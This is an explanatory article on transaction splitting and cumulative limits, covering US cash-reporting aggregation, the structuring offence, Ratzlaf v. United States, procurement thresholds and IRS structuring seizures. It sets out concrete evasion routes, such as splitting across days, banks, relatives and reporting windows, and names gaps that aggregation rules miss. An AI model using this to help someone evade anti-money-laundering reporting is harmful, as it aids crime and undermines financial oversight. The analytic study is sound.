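# Transaction splitting and cumulative limits: how thresholds are evaded and how running totals counter it

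## Why thresholds invite splitting

Many controls on money apply only above a certain amount, called a threshold. If the sum is large enough, a bank reports a cash deposit to the authorities, a second manager signs an invoice, or a city invites competing bids. Splitting means dividing one transaction into several so that each stays below the threshold and avoids the control. It occurs in banking, government contracting, company purchasing and taxation. The main technical remedy is to keep a running total and apply the control to that total instead of to each transaction.

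### Why controls start at an amount

Checking every transaction would take too much work. US financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and they filed roughly 167 million such reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. America's Credit Unions (2024), a trade association, thought an estimate of eight minutes per report reasonable, if perhaps too low. At that rate, even with the threshold in place, the decade's reports took about 22 million hours, the full-time work of some 1,100 people for ten years. Investigators opened about 5.4 percent of them in the government's main search portal. Small transactions vastly outnumber large ones, so the workload depends mostly on where the threshold is set. Had it risen with inflation since 1972, to about $72,880 by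 2023, the number of reports would have been at least 90 percent lower in every year GAO examined.

The other half of the case is that large transactions carry most of the risk. An official can waste at most $500 on a $500 purchase. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, studied more than 120,000 contracts of Colombian national bodies and found that 81 percent went through the simplest bidding format and only 5 percent through the most demanding. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, also writing on Colombia, describe thresholds as a trade-off between the burden of rules and the risk that officials with discretion will choose badly or corruptly.

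American experience with small purchases partly supports the trade-off. Federal employees buy minor supplies with a government payment card, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*, this spending grew from $527 million in fiscal 1993 to $19.5 billion in fiscal 2011. The cards were credited with cutting administrative costs, but auditors found varying degrees of waste, fraud and abuse. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* later sampled 300 of more than 17 million transactions from fiscal 2014 and also searched the data for suspicious cases. It found little evidence of potential fraud, although a sample of 300 can rule out only common fraud.

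All of this reasoning is based on individual transactions and on the assumption that a small transaction matters little. That assumption fails when the person the control is meant to catch can also decide how many transactions there will be.

### The jump in cost at the threshold

Crossing a threshold may trigger a report, a second approval, a competitive tender or stronger authentication, such as typing a PIN. An American bank reports a cash deposit of $12,000, for example. In a firm with a $1,000 limit, an office manager can order a $900 printer alone but needs the finance director's signature for one at $1,400. ORR, the British rail and road regulator, generally wants one quote for spending up to £5,000, three written quotes up to £25,000 and a formal competitive tender above that. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389*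 (2018), lets payment providers accept a card tap for up to €50 without stronger authentication, as long as the running total or count of such payments stays within a limit.

In each case, the procedure becomes more demanding as soon as a transaction crosses the threshold. A £25,000 order needs three quotes, but an order for one pound more needs a published tender. In Colombia, according to Ivars and Olave Cruz, the simplest bidding format takes around two weeks, the middle one around four and the full public auction around nine, so a purchase slightly over the upper threshold takes about five weeks longer than one just under it.

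Economists call such a jump a notch, and most of them dislike notches. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives an American example in which a married couple earning $30,000 could claim a tax credit of 50 percent on up to $2,000 of retirement savings, while a couple earning $30,001 could claim only 20 percent. One more dollar of income could cost them $600. Slemrod concludes that notches leave people worse off than smooth schedules would, unless they save administrative costs or are easier to notice and understand. Blinder and Rosen (1984), in *Notches*, were more favorable, arguing that some subsidy schemes work better with a notch. Many controls have no smooth alternative, since a public body cannot, for example, hold a tenth of a tender. It can still add intermediate steps, as ORR does, to replace one large jump with several smaller ones.

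The jump is the motive for splitting, and a little arithmetic shows when the motive is strong enough. Take a total V and a threshold T that applies to each transaction separately. The fewest pieces that will stay under the threshold is V divided by T, rounded up; call it n. (Where the control applies at T itself and not only above it, an exact multiple needs one piece more.) One transaction was necessary anyway, so splitting adds n − 1 extra pieces. If the control would have cost the person K, and each extra piece costs c, splitting pays when

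c < K / (n − 1).

For $45,000 under a $10,000 threshold, V/T is 4.5, so n is 5. The person can make five payments of $9,000, four more than without splitting. Suppose avoiding the control's delay, paperwork and unwelcome attention is worth $1,000 to the person. Splitting is then worthwhile if each extra payment costs less than $250. If an extra trip to the bank costs $40, the splitter spends $160 to avoid a $1,000 burden. If avoiding the control were worth only $100, the same four trips would cost $60 more than they saved, so the person would do better to accept the control.

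| Total | Fewest pieces of at most $10,000 | Extra pieces | Splitting pays if each extra piece costs less than (K = $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 2 | 1 | $1,000 |
| $45,000 | 5 | 4 | $250 |
| $100,000 | 10 | 9 | $111 |
| $1,000,000 | 100 | 99 | $10 |

With K fixed, large totals are hard to split profitably. Ivars and Olave Cruz expect the same of contracts, because a buyer must split a bigger contract into more small ones, each with its own paperwork. But K often grows with the total, and then large totals can still be profitable to split. For example, Slemrod reports that in one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the yearly property tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones, charged on the whole floor area. A home of 200 square metres would owe 10,940 shekels as one flat and 8,136 as two flats of 100. Every further square metre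 adds to the saving. Slemrod reports anecdotally that some people bought two adjacent flats and knocked down the wall between them.

The cost c includes time, fees, any bulk discount the splitter gives up, and the chance that one more transaction will attract notice. Other people can bear part of this cost. For example, an official who divides a public contract avoids weeks of procedure, while taxpayers pay any higher price. The cost also varies, and may be almost zero for an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as payments itself.

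Raising a threshold therefore frees many transactions from the control and makes the remaining ones easier to split. In October 2025, the US government raised its micro-purchase threshold, below which federal buyers can use a much lighter procedure, from $10,000 to $15,000 (Federal Register, 2025). If each order is counted separately, splitting a $45,000 purchase now takes three pieces instead of five, and the break-even cost per extra piece doubles from K/4 to K/2. The US Treasury is also considering higher reporting thresholds for banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

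### Ways to split

The simplest way to split a transaction is to spread it over time. Someone with $45,000 deposits $9,000 on each of five days, or a department orders ten laptops in March and ten more in April. This takes only patience, and it works if whoever applies the control checks each day or order separately.

Splitting across people or accounts is faster. Five relatives can each make one deposit on the same afternoon, or one person can spread the payments over five accounts. Even an honest bank may be unsure which payments to add together. One credit institution asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether the low-value payment limits apply to an account as a whole or separately to each person authorised to use it, and whether all of one person's cards count together. If the limits apply separately, each additional card or authorised person adds another allowance.

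Someone can also split a sum across institutions by depositing $9,000 at each of five banks. Each bank then has an accurate record of its own deposit, but none has a record of the $45,000 total.

In purchasing, a buyer can split a job between suppliers or categories. For example, they can order an office refit as furniture from one firm, cabling from a second and installation from a third. The choice of category matters more where thresholds differ, and the threshold for building works can be 25 times that for supplies and services. Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Understanding financial thresholds* lists £5,193,000 for works and £207,720 for supplies and services from January 2026, both including VAT.

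People can combine these methods. Three relatives using two banks each have six places to pay in money on a single day.

### Shaving, and small transactions that are innocent

Buyers can also stay below a threshold by shaving, which means lowering the amount of a single transaction until it falls just under. Ivars and Olave Cruz, who call this contract shifting, give the example of a Colombian buyer who faces a threshold of $7,112 and needs something that costs $7,250. The buyer can shave by writing the estimate down to $6,900, or split by awarding two contracts of $4,000. Shaving is practical only for purchases already close to the threshold, while splitting can start from a purchase of almost any size but increases the number of contracts. Ivars and Olave Cruz note that splitting is illegal in Colombia and shaving is not. Buyers can also give up the purchase. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus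 Discretion in Public Procurement*, found that extra scrutiny above a threshold in US federal contracting distorted the size of some awards and discouraged other purchases.

Some cases fall between shaving and splitting. Colombian law lets public bodies enlarge a contract after award by up to half its initial value. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that 46.2 percent of the contracts that buyers had kept just below the tender threshold later ended up above it. Each was formally one contract with a modest price, but the buyer in effect added the rest of the purchase after the procedure had been chosen, which is close to splitting over time.

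Splitting a purchase and shaving its value both leave a surplus of transactions just below the threshold, known as bunching, so the surplus alone does not show which practice produced it. If buyers had only shaved, about as many purchases should be missing just above Colombia's small-purchase threshold as are in surplus below it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that purchases missing between the threshold and one and a half times its value accounted for only 31 percent of the surplus. They then searched for splits directly, counting a purchase as matched if the same public body bought the same kind of product again within 45 days. Purchases just under the threshold were no more likely than other small purchases to have a match. They were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2 percent. The researchers conclude that splitting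 happens but explains little of the surplus, and that officials may also have moved purchases over from other procedures because the small-purchase procedure is cheap. Their search would miss a buyer who spread the pieces over several months or several product types, so it probably understates splitting.

At the higher Colombian threshold, where full tenders begin, the evidence conflicts. Ivars and Olave Cruz think splitting is the main method there. In their model, splitting is worthwhile because each piece below a high threshold is valuable enough to justify its own paperwork. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño can match 80 percent of the surplus below the threshold with purchases missing just above it, which looks more like shaving. The two studies cover different public bodies and years, and nobody has yet reconciled their findings.

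Most small transactions are small for ordinary reasons. A shop deposits its takings every evening, and a school buys paper when it runs out. Even deliberate division can be legitimate. GIACC's *Module 3*, training material on corruption in construction projects, notes that dividing work into separate packages can make commercial sense, but is an abuse when done to get below the bidding threshold. Two identical sets of contracts may therefore differ only in the buyer's purpose.

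### Forbidding, detecting, adding up

Authorities and companies can forbid splitting a transaction to escape a control, making it an offence or a breach of company rules even if every piece is lawful by itself. To enforce this, someone still has to notice the pieces and show that they were split for that purpose. Authorities and companies can also search the records for pieces that belong together, but this finds the splitting only after the money has moved.

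The third is to use an aggregation rule, which adds up several transactions and compares the total with the threshold. The US definition of a micro-purchase includes such a rule. According to GSA SmartPay's *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025), a notice from the government's card programme, the "aggregate amount" of the acquisition must not exceed the threshold. Five $9,000 orders that together make up one acquisition count as $45,000, so the buyer gains nothing by dividing them.

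An aggregate limit caps the sum of transactions, over a period or indefinitely, such as a budget of $10,000 a month. A velocity limit caps the amount or number of transactions within a stated time, such as $500 or three withdrawals a day from a cash machine. A monthly budget is both. Splitting a payment does not evade a cap on the total, because every piece counts toward it. Under a $10,000 monthly cap, the system stops a second payment of $9,000, which would bring the total to $18,000. If the payments are $900 each, the twelfth fails. To move $45,000, the payer must spread it over five months or use accounts under additional identities, whose totals start at zero.

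Cumulative limits also affect people who aren't trying to evade anything. The European payment rules let providers skip stronger authentication for small payments only up to a certain running total or a certain number of payments in a row. The Paypers reported that, while the rules were still a proposal, the retailers' association Ecommerce Europe objected that a customer who bought six songs at €0.99 each would have to authenticate for the sixth, even though the total was under €6.

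## How cash reporting rules add up transactions

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the US Treasury require financial institutions to report cash transactions, and in 1972 the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. An institution that handles more than that in cash for someone in a day files a currency transaction report (CTR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database police and other agencies can search. According to GAO, the Treasury has required institutions to add up related transactions since 1987. It introduced this rule in response to structuring, the practice of arranging cash transactions to evade the report.

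### What goes into the total

Cash reporting rules count only physical money. FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, defines currency as the coins and paper money of the United States or any other country. The rules cover cash deposits and withdrawals, including those at cash machines, as well as loan payments in cash, exchanges of small bills for large ones, and cashier's checks or money transfers bought with cash. They do not cover an electronic transfer of $50,000 between two accounts.

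The bank totals cash in and cash out separately and files a report only if either total is more than $10,000. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and withdraws $6,000 in the afternoon has moved $12,000 in cash, but neither total is high enough for a report. A single deposit of exactly $10,000 also goes unreported.

When a total passes the threshold, the bank checks the identity of the person at the counter against a document such as a driver's license and records whom that person is acting for. It has 15 calendar days to file the report. Banks can exempt other banks, government agencies, listed companies and some regular business customers. Larger banks told GAO that they made little use of exemptions because they took more time and money than filing the reports and carried a greater risk of breaking the rules.

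### Adding up by day, bank and person

Under section 1010.313 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Aggregation*), an institution must treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and either the cash in or the cash out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. All its domestic branches count as one institution for this purpose.

Suppose a woman deposits $18,000 in cash into her own account by making two deposits of $9,000 on the same business day, at two branches of the same bank. The bank must file a report. Neither teller handles more than $9,000, but the bank has to add up deposits across its branches, and the account number shows that both are for the same person, so her total for the day is $18,000.

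If a customer deposits $9,000 in cash on Tuesday and $9,000 on Wednesday, the bank files no currency transaction report (CTR), because the total resets each business day. The Treasury Department's *Administrative Rulings* include a similar case from June 1988, in which a teller noticed the same person buying between $9,000 and $9,900 of cashier's checks with cash every day. A customer who kept to $10,000 a day could put $2.5 million through one bank in 250 business days without a CTR, although the bank would have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it suspected structuring.

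Banks must treat deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday as if they had arrived on the next business day, so deposits made on different days can count toward the same day's total. If the woman put $9,000 in the night-deposit box on Saturday and took the other $9,000 to the counter on Monday, the bank would count both as Monday deposits and report $18,000.

If she takes $9,000 to each of two banks on the same Tuesday, again neither bank files a CTR. Each bank adds up only the transactions at its own branches, so each total is $9,000. FinCEN's database does not close this gap, because it receives a CTR only after a single institution's total has passed $10,000.

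In these examples the money goes into the woman's own account, but the rule also covers people who handle cash for others. If two employees each pay $6,000 of takings into their employer's account on the same day, the bank adds the deposits together because both were made on the employer's behalf. If a courier pays $6,000 into a bakery's account and $6,000 into a florist's, the courier has passed the threshold even though neither shop has. The bank must report the deposits if it knows the same courier made both.

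Whether a bank knows that the same person made two deposits depends largely on whether it asked who brought in the cash. GAO found that some banks record the name of everyone who brings in cash, while others do so only above a low amount such as $500. Three large banks read the rule differently and did not collect names for transactions below $10,000. The courier's two deposits could therefore produce a report at one bank and none at another. A bank that collects fewer names has fewer transactions to add up, and it has little reason to collect more because the rule covers only the connections it knows about.

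According to the FFIEC, banks should presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have a common owner. If one person owns three such shops and each deposits $9,000, the bank should not add the deposits up to $27,000 for that reason alone. It should add them together if it finds that the shops are not really run separately, for example because they share staff and an address, or because one repeatedly pays another's bills.

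### Longer and looser windows

Canada also adds up cash, but over 24 hours instead of a business day. Banks, casinos and other reporting businesses must report cash totaling C$10,000 or more that they receive within 24 hours, if they know it was paid in by or for the same person. Each business decides in advance when its 24 hours begin. Someone who deposits C$9,000 shortly before that time and C$9,000 shortly after it has two separate totals, both below the threshold.

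The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation 2024/1624, applies from July 10, 2027 and sets no fixed period for adding up payments. It bars businesses from making or accepting cash payments of more than €10,000 for goods or services, whether in one operation or in several that appear to be linked. Payments can be linked by a similar origin, destination and purpose. A buyer who gives a dealer €9,000 on Tuesday and €9,000 on Wednesday for the same car therefore breaks the limit, although an American bank would not add two such deposits together for CTR purposes. The drawback is that the dealer has to judge which payments belong together, whereas an American bank can leave much of that work to software that sorts transactions by date and account.

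### What the reports cost and who reads them

For the study behind the figures in the previous section, GAO analyzed FinCEN's filing data for fiscal years 2014 to 2023. It also surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, and 60 percent replied. GAO interviewed 13 banks and credit unions, along with industry groups, regulators and police. Annual filings grew from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in fiscal 2023.

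The 5.4 percent figure for reports opened covers only FinCEN's own portal. Some agencies also download the reports to their internal systems, so GAO combined the two sources for fiscal 2023 and found that agencies had opened less than 3 percent of the ten years' reports in that one year. Both figures are rough measures of use, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading them, or read the main details on a search screen without leaving a record.

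Many of the banks and credit unions complained about aggregation. They found it hardest to add up transactions by the person at the counter, who is often not a customer. They cannot tell in the morning whether that person will return with more cash in the afternoon, so some collect personal details that never go into a report. Aggregation is harder for casinos because players don't need an account, and staff sometimes use surveillance to work out who bought what. Gaming industry representatives said that reviewing and aggregating one day's reports usually took 7 to 12 hours.

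Police complained instead that a large combined report can include hundreds of unconnected people, which makes it hard to follow the money. One bank had produced reports with more than 750 parties and now splits them by region. Yet in fiscal 2023 agencies opened 52 percent of the reports that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3 percent of those that named one to five. GAO cautions that this may be a poor measure of their value, because a report with more names turns up in more searches. It recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the aggregation requirements, and FinCEN agreed.

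The CTR threshold may be useful even though only a small share of the reports are opened, partly because it makes people split their cash, which banks can notice. Officials from most of the agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the CTR and change their behavior to avoid it, which exposes them in other ways. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in SARs in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

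In the survey, an estimated 91 percent of agencies called CTRs important to their investigations or prosecutions. But about 90 percent said they could have used SARs on suspicious activity other than structuring instead, and 64 percent thought they would have worked about as efficiently that way. Agencies gave similar answers about SARs on structuring, but those are a weaker substitute than these answers suggest, because nobody would have a reason to structure transactions if there were no CTR to avoid.

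### Lowering the threshold at the border

In 1988 Congress let the Treasury require extra reports on transactions below $10,000 by issuing geographic targeting orders. Each order covers businesses in a chosen area for up to 180 days and can be renewed. Since 2025 FinCEN has used these orders to target drug cartels' money along the Mexican border, applying them to money services businesses such as check cashers, currency exchanges and money transfer shops.

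| In force | Cash transactions reported, up to $10,000 | Area |
|---|---|---|
| April 14 to September 9, 2025 | More than $200 | 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas |
| September 10, 2025 to March 6, 2026 | $1,000 or more | Two Arizona counties and more of Texas added |
| March 7 to September 2, 2026 | $1,000 or more | More counties in Arizona and New Mexico added |
| September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027 | $1,000 or more | ZIP codes in Texas and New Mexico only |

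FinCEN (2025) said it raised the threshold from $200 to $1,000 to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses. The current order is FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026).

These orders lowered the reporting threshold but not the amount at which businesses must start adding transactions together. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives the example of a customer who, in a single sale, cashes a $950 check and exchanges $950 of foreign currency. The business files no report, because each transaction is below $1,000 and the aggregation rule applies only to totals above $10,000. By the same reasoning, a business would file a CTR for a customer who changed $1,000 once, but not for one who changed $900 ten times in a day, $9,000 in all.

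Splitting is unusually easy under such an order, since the customer can do it at one counter in one visit. The ban on structuring covers these orders, and FinCEN encourages businesses to file SARs voluntarily on customers who try to get around them. But a shop clerk has to notice the splitting, which a running total would catch automatically. A lower aggregation threshold, however, would require shops to identify and track customers from very small amounts upward.

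Customers can also avoid the orders by going elsewhere. When the Treasury wrote its rules for targeting orders in 1989, it planned to keep the orders confidential, because otherwise "criminals merely will move on to another non-targeted branch." In 2025 FinCEN published the order, with its list of ZIP codes, a month before it took effect. *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a decision by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes the effect on a small San Diego shop during the one week the order applied there. The owner said she lost 50 to 60 percent of the customers she told about the new requirements. Several said they would use shops in other ZIP codes, one of which was five minutes away by car. Her figures are a plaintiff's own estimates, but similar businesses in San Diego and Texas reported comparable losses.

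The shop, Novedades, had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, so it had never filed a CTR. The order's $200 threshold covered at least 99 percent of its business. The owner estimated that the extra paperwork would take 14 to 17 hours a day, assuming about 25 minutes per report. That estimate looks low, because the shop counted 2,200 to 2,500 transactions a month, which would take 30 hours a day or more at 25 minutes each. The eight-minute estimate for a CTR is an average that includes large banks with automated systems. FinCEN estimated 22 to 24 minutes for non-bank businesses without automation, and the average stated on the form is 40.

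On July 13, 2026, the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to uphold a preliminary injunction that stops FinCEN from enforcing the $200 order in the Southern District of California. The majority thought the order was probably unlawful because it applied to every money services business in areas with more than a million people, which made it a general rule that FinCEN should have proposed and opened to comment first. The majority also thought FinCEN had failed to consider what compliance would cost. The dissenting judge thought the lower court had relied on blanket claims of financial burden and should look again at whether the shop faced irreparable harm. The Treasury can still propose a lower threshold through ordinary rulemaking.

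FinCEN left California and Arizona out of its next order, in September. In Texas, district courts in San Antonio and El Paso blocked the original order for the businesses that sued. The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where one judge suggested at a November 2025 hearing that the choice of ZIP codes was "random," according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025). The court had still not ruled by September 3, 2026, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026).

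### Raising the threshold to $30,000

For the rest of the country, the pressure is to raise the threshold. The U.S. Senate's *S. 3017*, introduced in October 2025, would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000. In the House, Representative Loudermilk's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1799* (2026) proposed the same figure, adjusted for inflation every five years. Community banks also want $30,000, according to Independent Banker's *ICBA, state affiliates urge Treasury to raise SAR, CTR thresholds*.

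The Treasury could change the threshold without Congress, since it set it by regulation. In June 2026 House Republicans wrote to FinCEN to ask for higher thresholds. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported their estimate that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act costs the financial sector $59 billion a year, a figure that covers far more than CTRs. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July that the thresholds "are being discussed at the highest levels of Treasury leadership" (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). But FinCEN had not included a change in its proposed overhaul of the anti-money-laundering rules, and the threshold was still $10,000 when FinCEN renewed the border order in September.

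In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a proposal that would have required financial institutions to keep records of some cross-border transfers of $250 or more, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*. The threshold for those records stays at $3,000.

Inflation is the simplest argument for raising the CTR threshold. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that $10,000 could buy two Corvettes when the Treasury chose the figure, and that nobody has published data showing that it is the right amount for catching criminals. A full adjustment for inflation would raise the threshold to $72,880, but GAO calculated that even a $20,000 threshold would have cut fiscal 2023 filings by 65 percent.

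Most law enforcement agencies disagree. An estimated 76 percent told GAO that a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime, and Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators expected to lose leads. In fiscal 2023, agencies opened 3.4 percent of the reports above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those below. But because small reports are so numerous, agencies still opened more reports of $20,000 or less than of any larger size.

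A higher threshold would also let splitters move more cash without a report. If it were $30,000 a day, the most cash a customer could take to one bank over 250 business days without a CTR would rise from $2.5 million to $7.5 million. Banks would probably also file fewer SARs on structuring, since customers who now keep their deposits under $10,000 would have less reason to do so.

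## Making the splitting itself an offence

A customer who deposits $9,000 in cash on Tuesday and $9,000 on Wednesday avoids a CTR, but if she chose those amounts for that purpose, she has committed a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. Congress made structuring an offence in 1986, a year before the Treasury introduced the aggregation rule, and the offence covers the splits that the rule misses.

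Before splitting itself became an offence, prosecutors struggled to convict splitters because the duty to report belonged to the bank. A customer who bought several cashier's checks, each for just under $10,000, kept information from the government without breaking any reporting duty. Prosecutors relied on general laws against concealing facts from federal agencies, and appeals courts disagreed about whether those laws applied. In 1983 one court ruled against a man who had bought about 21 checks worth a total of $185,200 under various names, some of them false, and who argued that he had no duty to report anything. Three later decisions favored the splitters, and Congress wrote the new offence to override them. Justice Harry Blackmun tells this history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the main case on the offence.

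### What the offence covers

Section 5324 of title 31, the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, bans causing a bank not to file a report, causing it to file one with a material omission or misstatement, or structuring a transaction, if the purpose is to evade the reporting requirement. It also bans attempts and helping someone else to structure. Section 1010.314 of the Treasury's regulations, the eCFR's *Structured transactions*, repeats these bans for CTRs. The statute has parallel bans for the cash reports that ordinary businesses file and for reports on cash that people carry across the border.

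Under the regulations, a person can structure with one or more cash transactions, in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, according to joint guidance from FinCEN and the banking regulators (FinCEN, 2025). The total need not exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day. The woman with $18,000 in the previous section could therefore commit the offence whether or not the bank has to file a report.

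| What she does with $18,000 in cash | Must a bank file a CTR? | Is it structuring if she means to avoid a CTR? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits $9,000 at each of two branches of one bank on the same day | Yes | Yes |
| Deposits $9,000 on Tuesday and $9,000 on Wednesday | No | Yes |
| Deposits $9,000 at each of two banks on the same day | No | Yes |
| Deposits all of it at once | Yes | No |

If she uses two branches, the bank still files the report, but she has broken the law anyway. A Senate committee gave almost the same example in 1986, with a person who turns $18,000 into two $9,000 cashier's checks at two banks or on two days. It added that someone who did this for a reason other than avoiding a report would not be liable, nor would someone who split $2,000 into four payments of $500, because no bank would have had to report the full amount.

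A single transaction can be enough. Someone with $10,500 who deposits $9,900 and keeps the rest at home to avoid a report has structured.

Guilt depends on why the customer chose the amounts, so the offence applies over any period and across banks. A fixed total can't separate the guilty from the innocent in the same way. A two-day window would catch deposits on Tuesday and Wednesday but not on Tuesday and Friday, while a one-year window would catch nearly every shop that takes cash. A baker who deposits $9,000 of takings every evening and a drug dealer who deposits $9,000 at a time to avoid reports leave identical bank records, but only the dealer is guilty of structuring. The disadvantage of the offence is that someone has to prove the dealer's purpose, usually after the money has moved.

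### *Ratzlaf v. United States*

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a blackjack debt of $160,000 at the High Sierra Casino in Nevada. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash and said he did not want a written report of the payment. The casino told him it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the whole debt without filing a report. It lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to the local banks.

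The banks also had to report cash above $10,000, so Ratzlaf bought $9,500 checks, each from a different bank, and used them to pay off $76,000. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy two checks but canceled the purchase when they heard that the bank would have to file a report. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more checks, a form of structuring known as smurfing. Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife and the casino employee, but did not claim that the cash came from crime.

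Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the reports and had meant to avoid them, but argued that he had not known this was illegal. The penalty clause at the time applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law, but the trial judge told the jury that Ratzlaf's ignorance of the ban did not matter. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him and sentenced him to prison.

In January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful. The ban already applied only to people who meant to evade the report, so "willfully" in the penalty clause would add nothing unless it required something more. Appeals courts had also read the word to require knowledge of a legal duty when applying it to other reporting rules in the same law.

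The government answered that anyone who deliberately evades a report must know it is wrong. Ginsburg disagreed, writing that "currency structuring is not inevitably nefarious." A business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also cited an 1862 tax of two cents on every check for $20 or more. The Court had said in 1873 that a person who paid a $20 debt with two $10 checks had avoided the tax legally.

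Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, relied on the general rule that ignorance of the law is no defence. He argued that a person who knows about the report and works around it already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and so has fair warning. He also rejected the comparison with tax, because legal ways of avoiding tax are an established part of the tax system, whereas structuring deprives the government of all the information that the report would have provided. He predicted that the ruling would make prosecution "difficult or impossible in most cases." Ginsburg replied that juries could infer knowledge of the ban from what a defendant did.

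The dissent had the better evidence of what Congress wanted. Ten of the eleven appeals courts to rule on the question had not required knowledge of the ban. The majority's strongest argument was about the wording, and Ginsburg noted that Congress could have dropped the knowledge requirement. Congress did so in September 1994, eight months after the decision, by giving section 5324 its own penalty clause, which applies to "whoever violates this section" and does not contain the word "willfully."

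### What prosecutors must prove now

In *Testimony of John P. Cronan* (2018), the then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division told a congressional subcommittee that the offence has three elements. The person must have structured transactions, known about the reporting requirement and intended to evade it. Prosecutors do not have to show that the person knew structuring was a crime, that the money had an illegal source or that a bank failed to file a report.

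Under this test, Ratzlaf's admissions would have been enough to convict him. The business owner in Ginsburg's example would probably be guilty too, if she knew about the reports and kept her deposits small to avoid one. When they argued the case, government lawyers accepted that their reading of the law would have this result. The maximum sentence rises from five years to ten if the person structures while breaking another federal law, or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

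Cronan defended making structuring an offence without requiring proof of an underlying crime. Currency transaction reports are supposed to lead investigators to crimes they do not yet know about, and structuring keeps those reports from being filed. If prosecutors first had to prove the drug sale or the tax fraud, the people who hid their money best would be the hardest to convict. Cronan stressed that merely depositing $9,000 is not a crime, because the government must prove an intent to evade the reporting requirement.

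That is strong protection at a criminal trial, because prosecutors must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. But the government can also take structured money through civil forfeiture, a court action against the property that requires no criminal charge or conviction. Agents need a warrant to seize a bank account, and a judge will grant one if there is probable cause to believe that the owner structured transactions. To keep the money, the government must show only that structuring was more likely than not, and it doesn't have to show this if the owner gives up or settles.

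### Seizures based on a pattern

From 2005 to 2012, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized more than $242 million in over 2,500 suspected structuring cases, according to IRS data obtained by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represented some of the owners. One owner, Carole Hinders, ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa that made frequent small deposits. The IRS seized her bank account without charging her with a crime, and she eventually got the money back.

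The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, then investigated how common such cases were. Its *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined a random sample from 431 IRS investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 that had led to civil seizures mainly for structuring. After dropping a few that did not fit, the auditors had 301 cases and could determine the source of the money in 278. They found no evidence of an illegal source in 252 of those, or 91 percent. Most of the 252 involved cash-heavy businesses, such as restaurants, gas stations, jewelry stores and scrap metal dealers.

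The IRS had identified tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. The other 231 showed no sign of any offence except the alleged structuring, and the owners in those cases forfeited $17.1 million. Some of them may still have owed tax, which could easily have gone unnoticed because only five of the 301 cases showed any sign of a civil tax audit. In 39 of the 229 interviews that the auditors could read, owners said they had wanted to keep their transactions from the government, including one who "wanted to stay off the IRS's radar."

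Agents relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. The auditors obtained documents setting out the grounds for suspicion in 235 cases:

| What the documents contained | Share of 235 cases |
|---|---|
| Cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 | 89% |
| Cash transactions on consecutive days | 86% |
| Several cash transactions on the same day | 64% |
| Interviews with bank employees | 40% |
| Same-day transactions on which the bank had filed a CTR | 37% |
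| Some single transactions above $10,000 | 29% |
| Interviews with the owner before the seizure | 3% |

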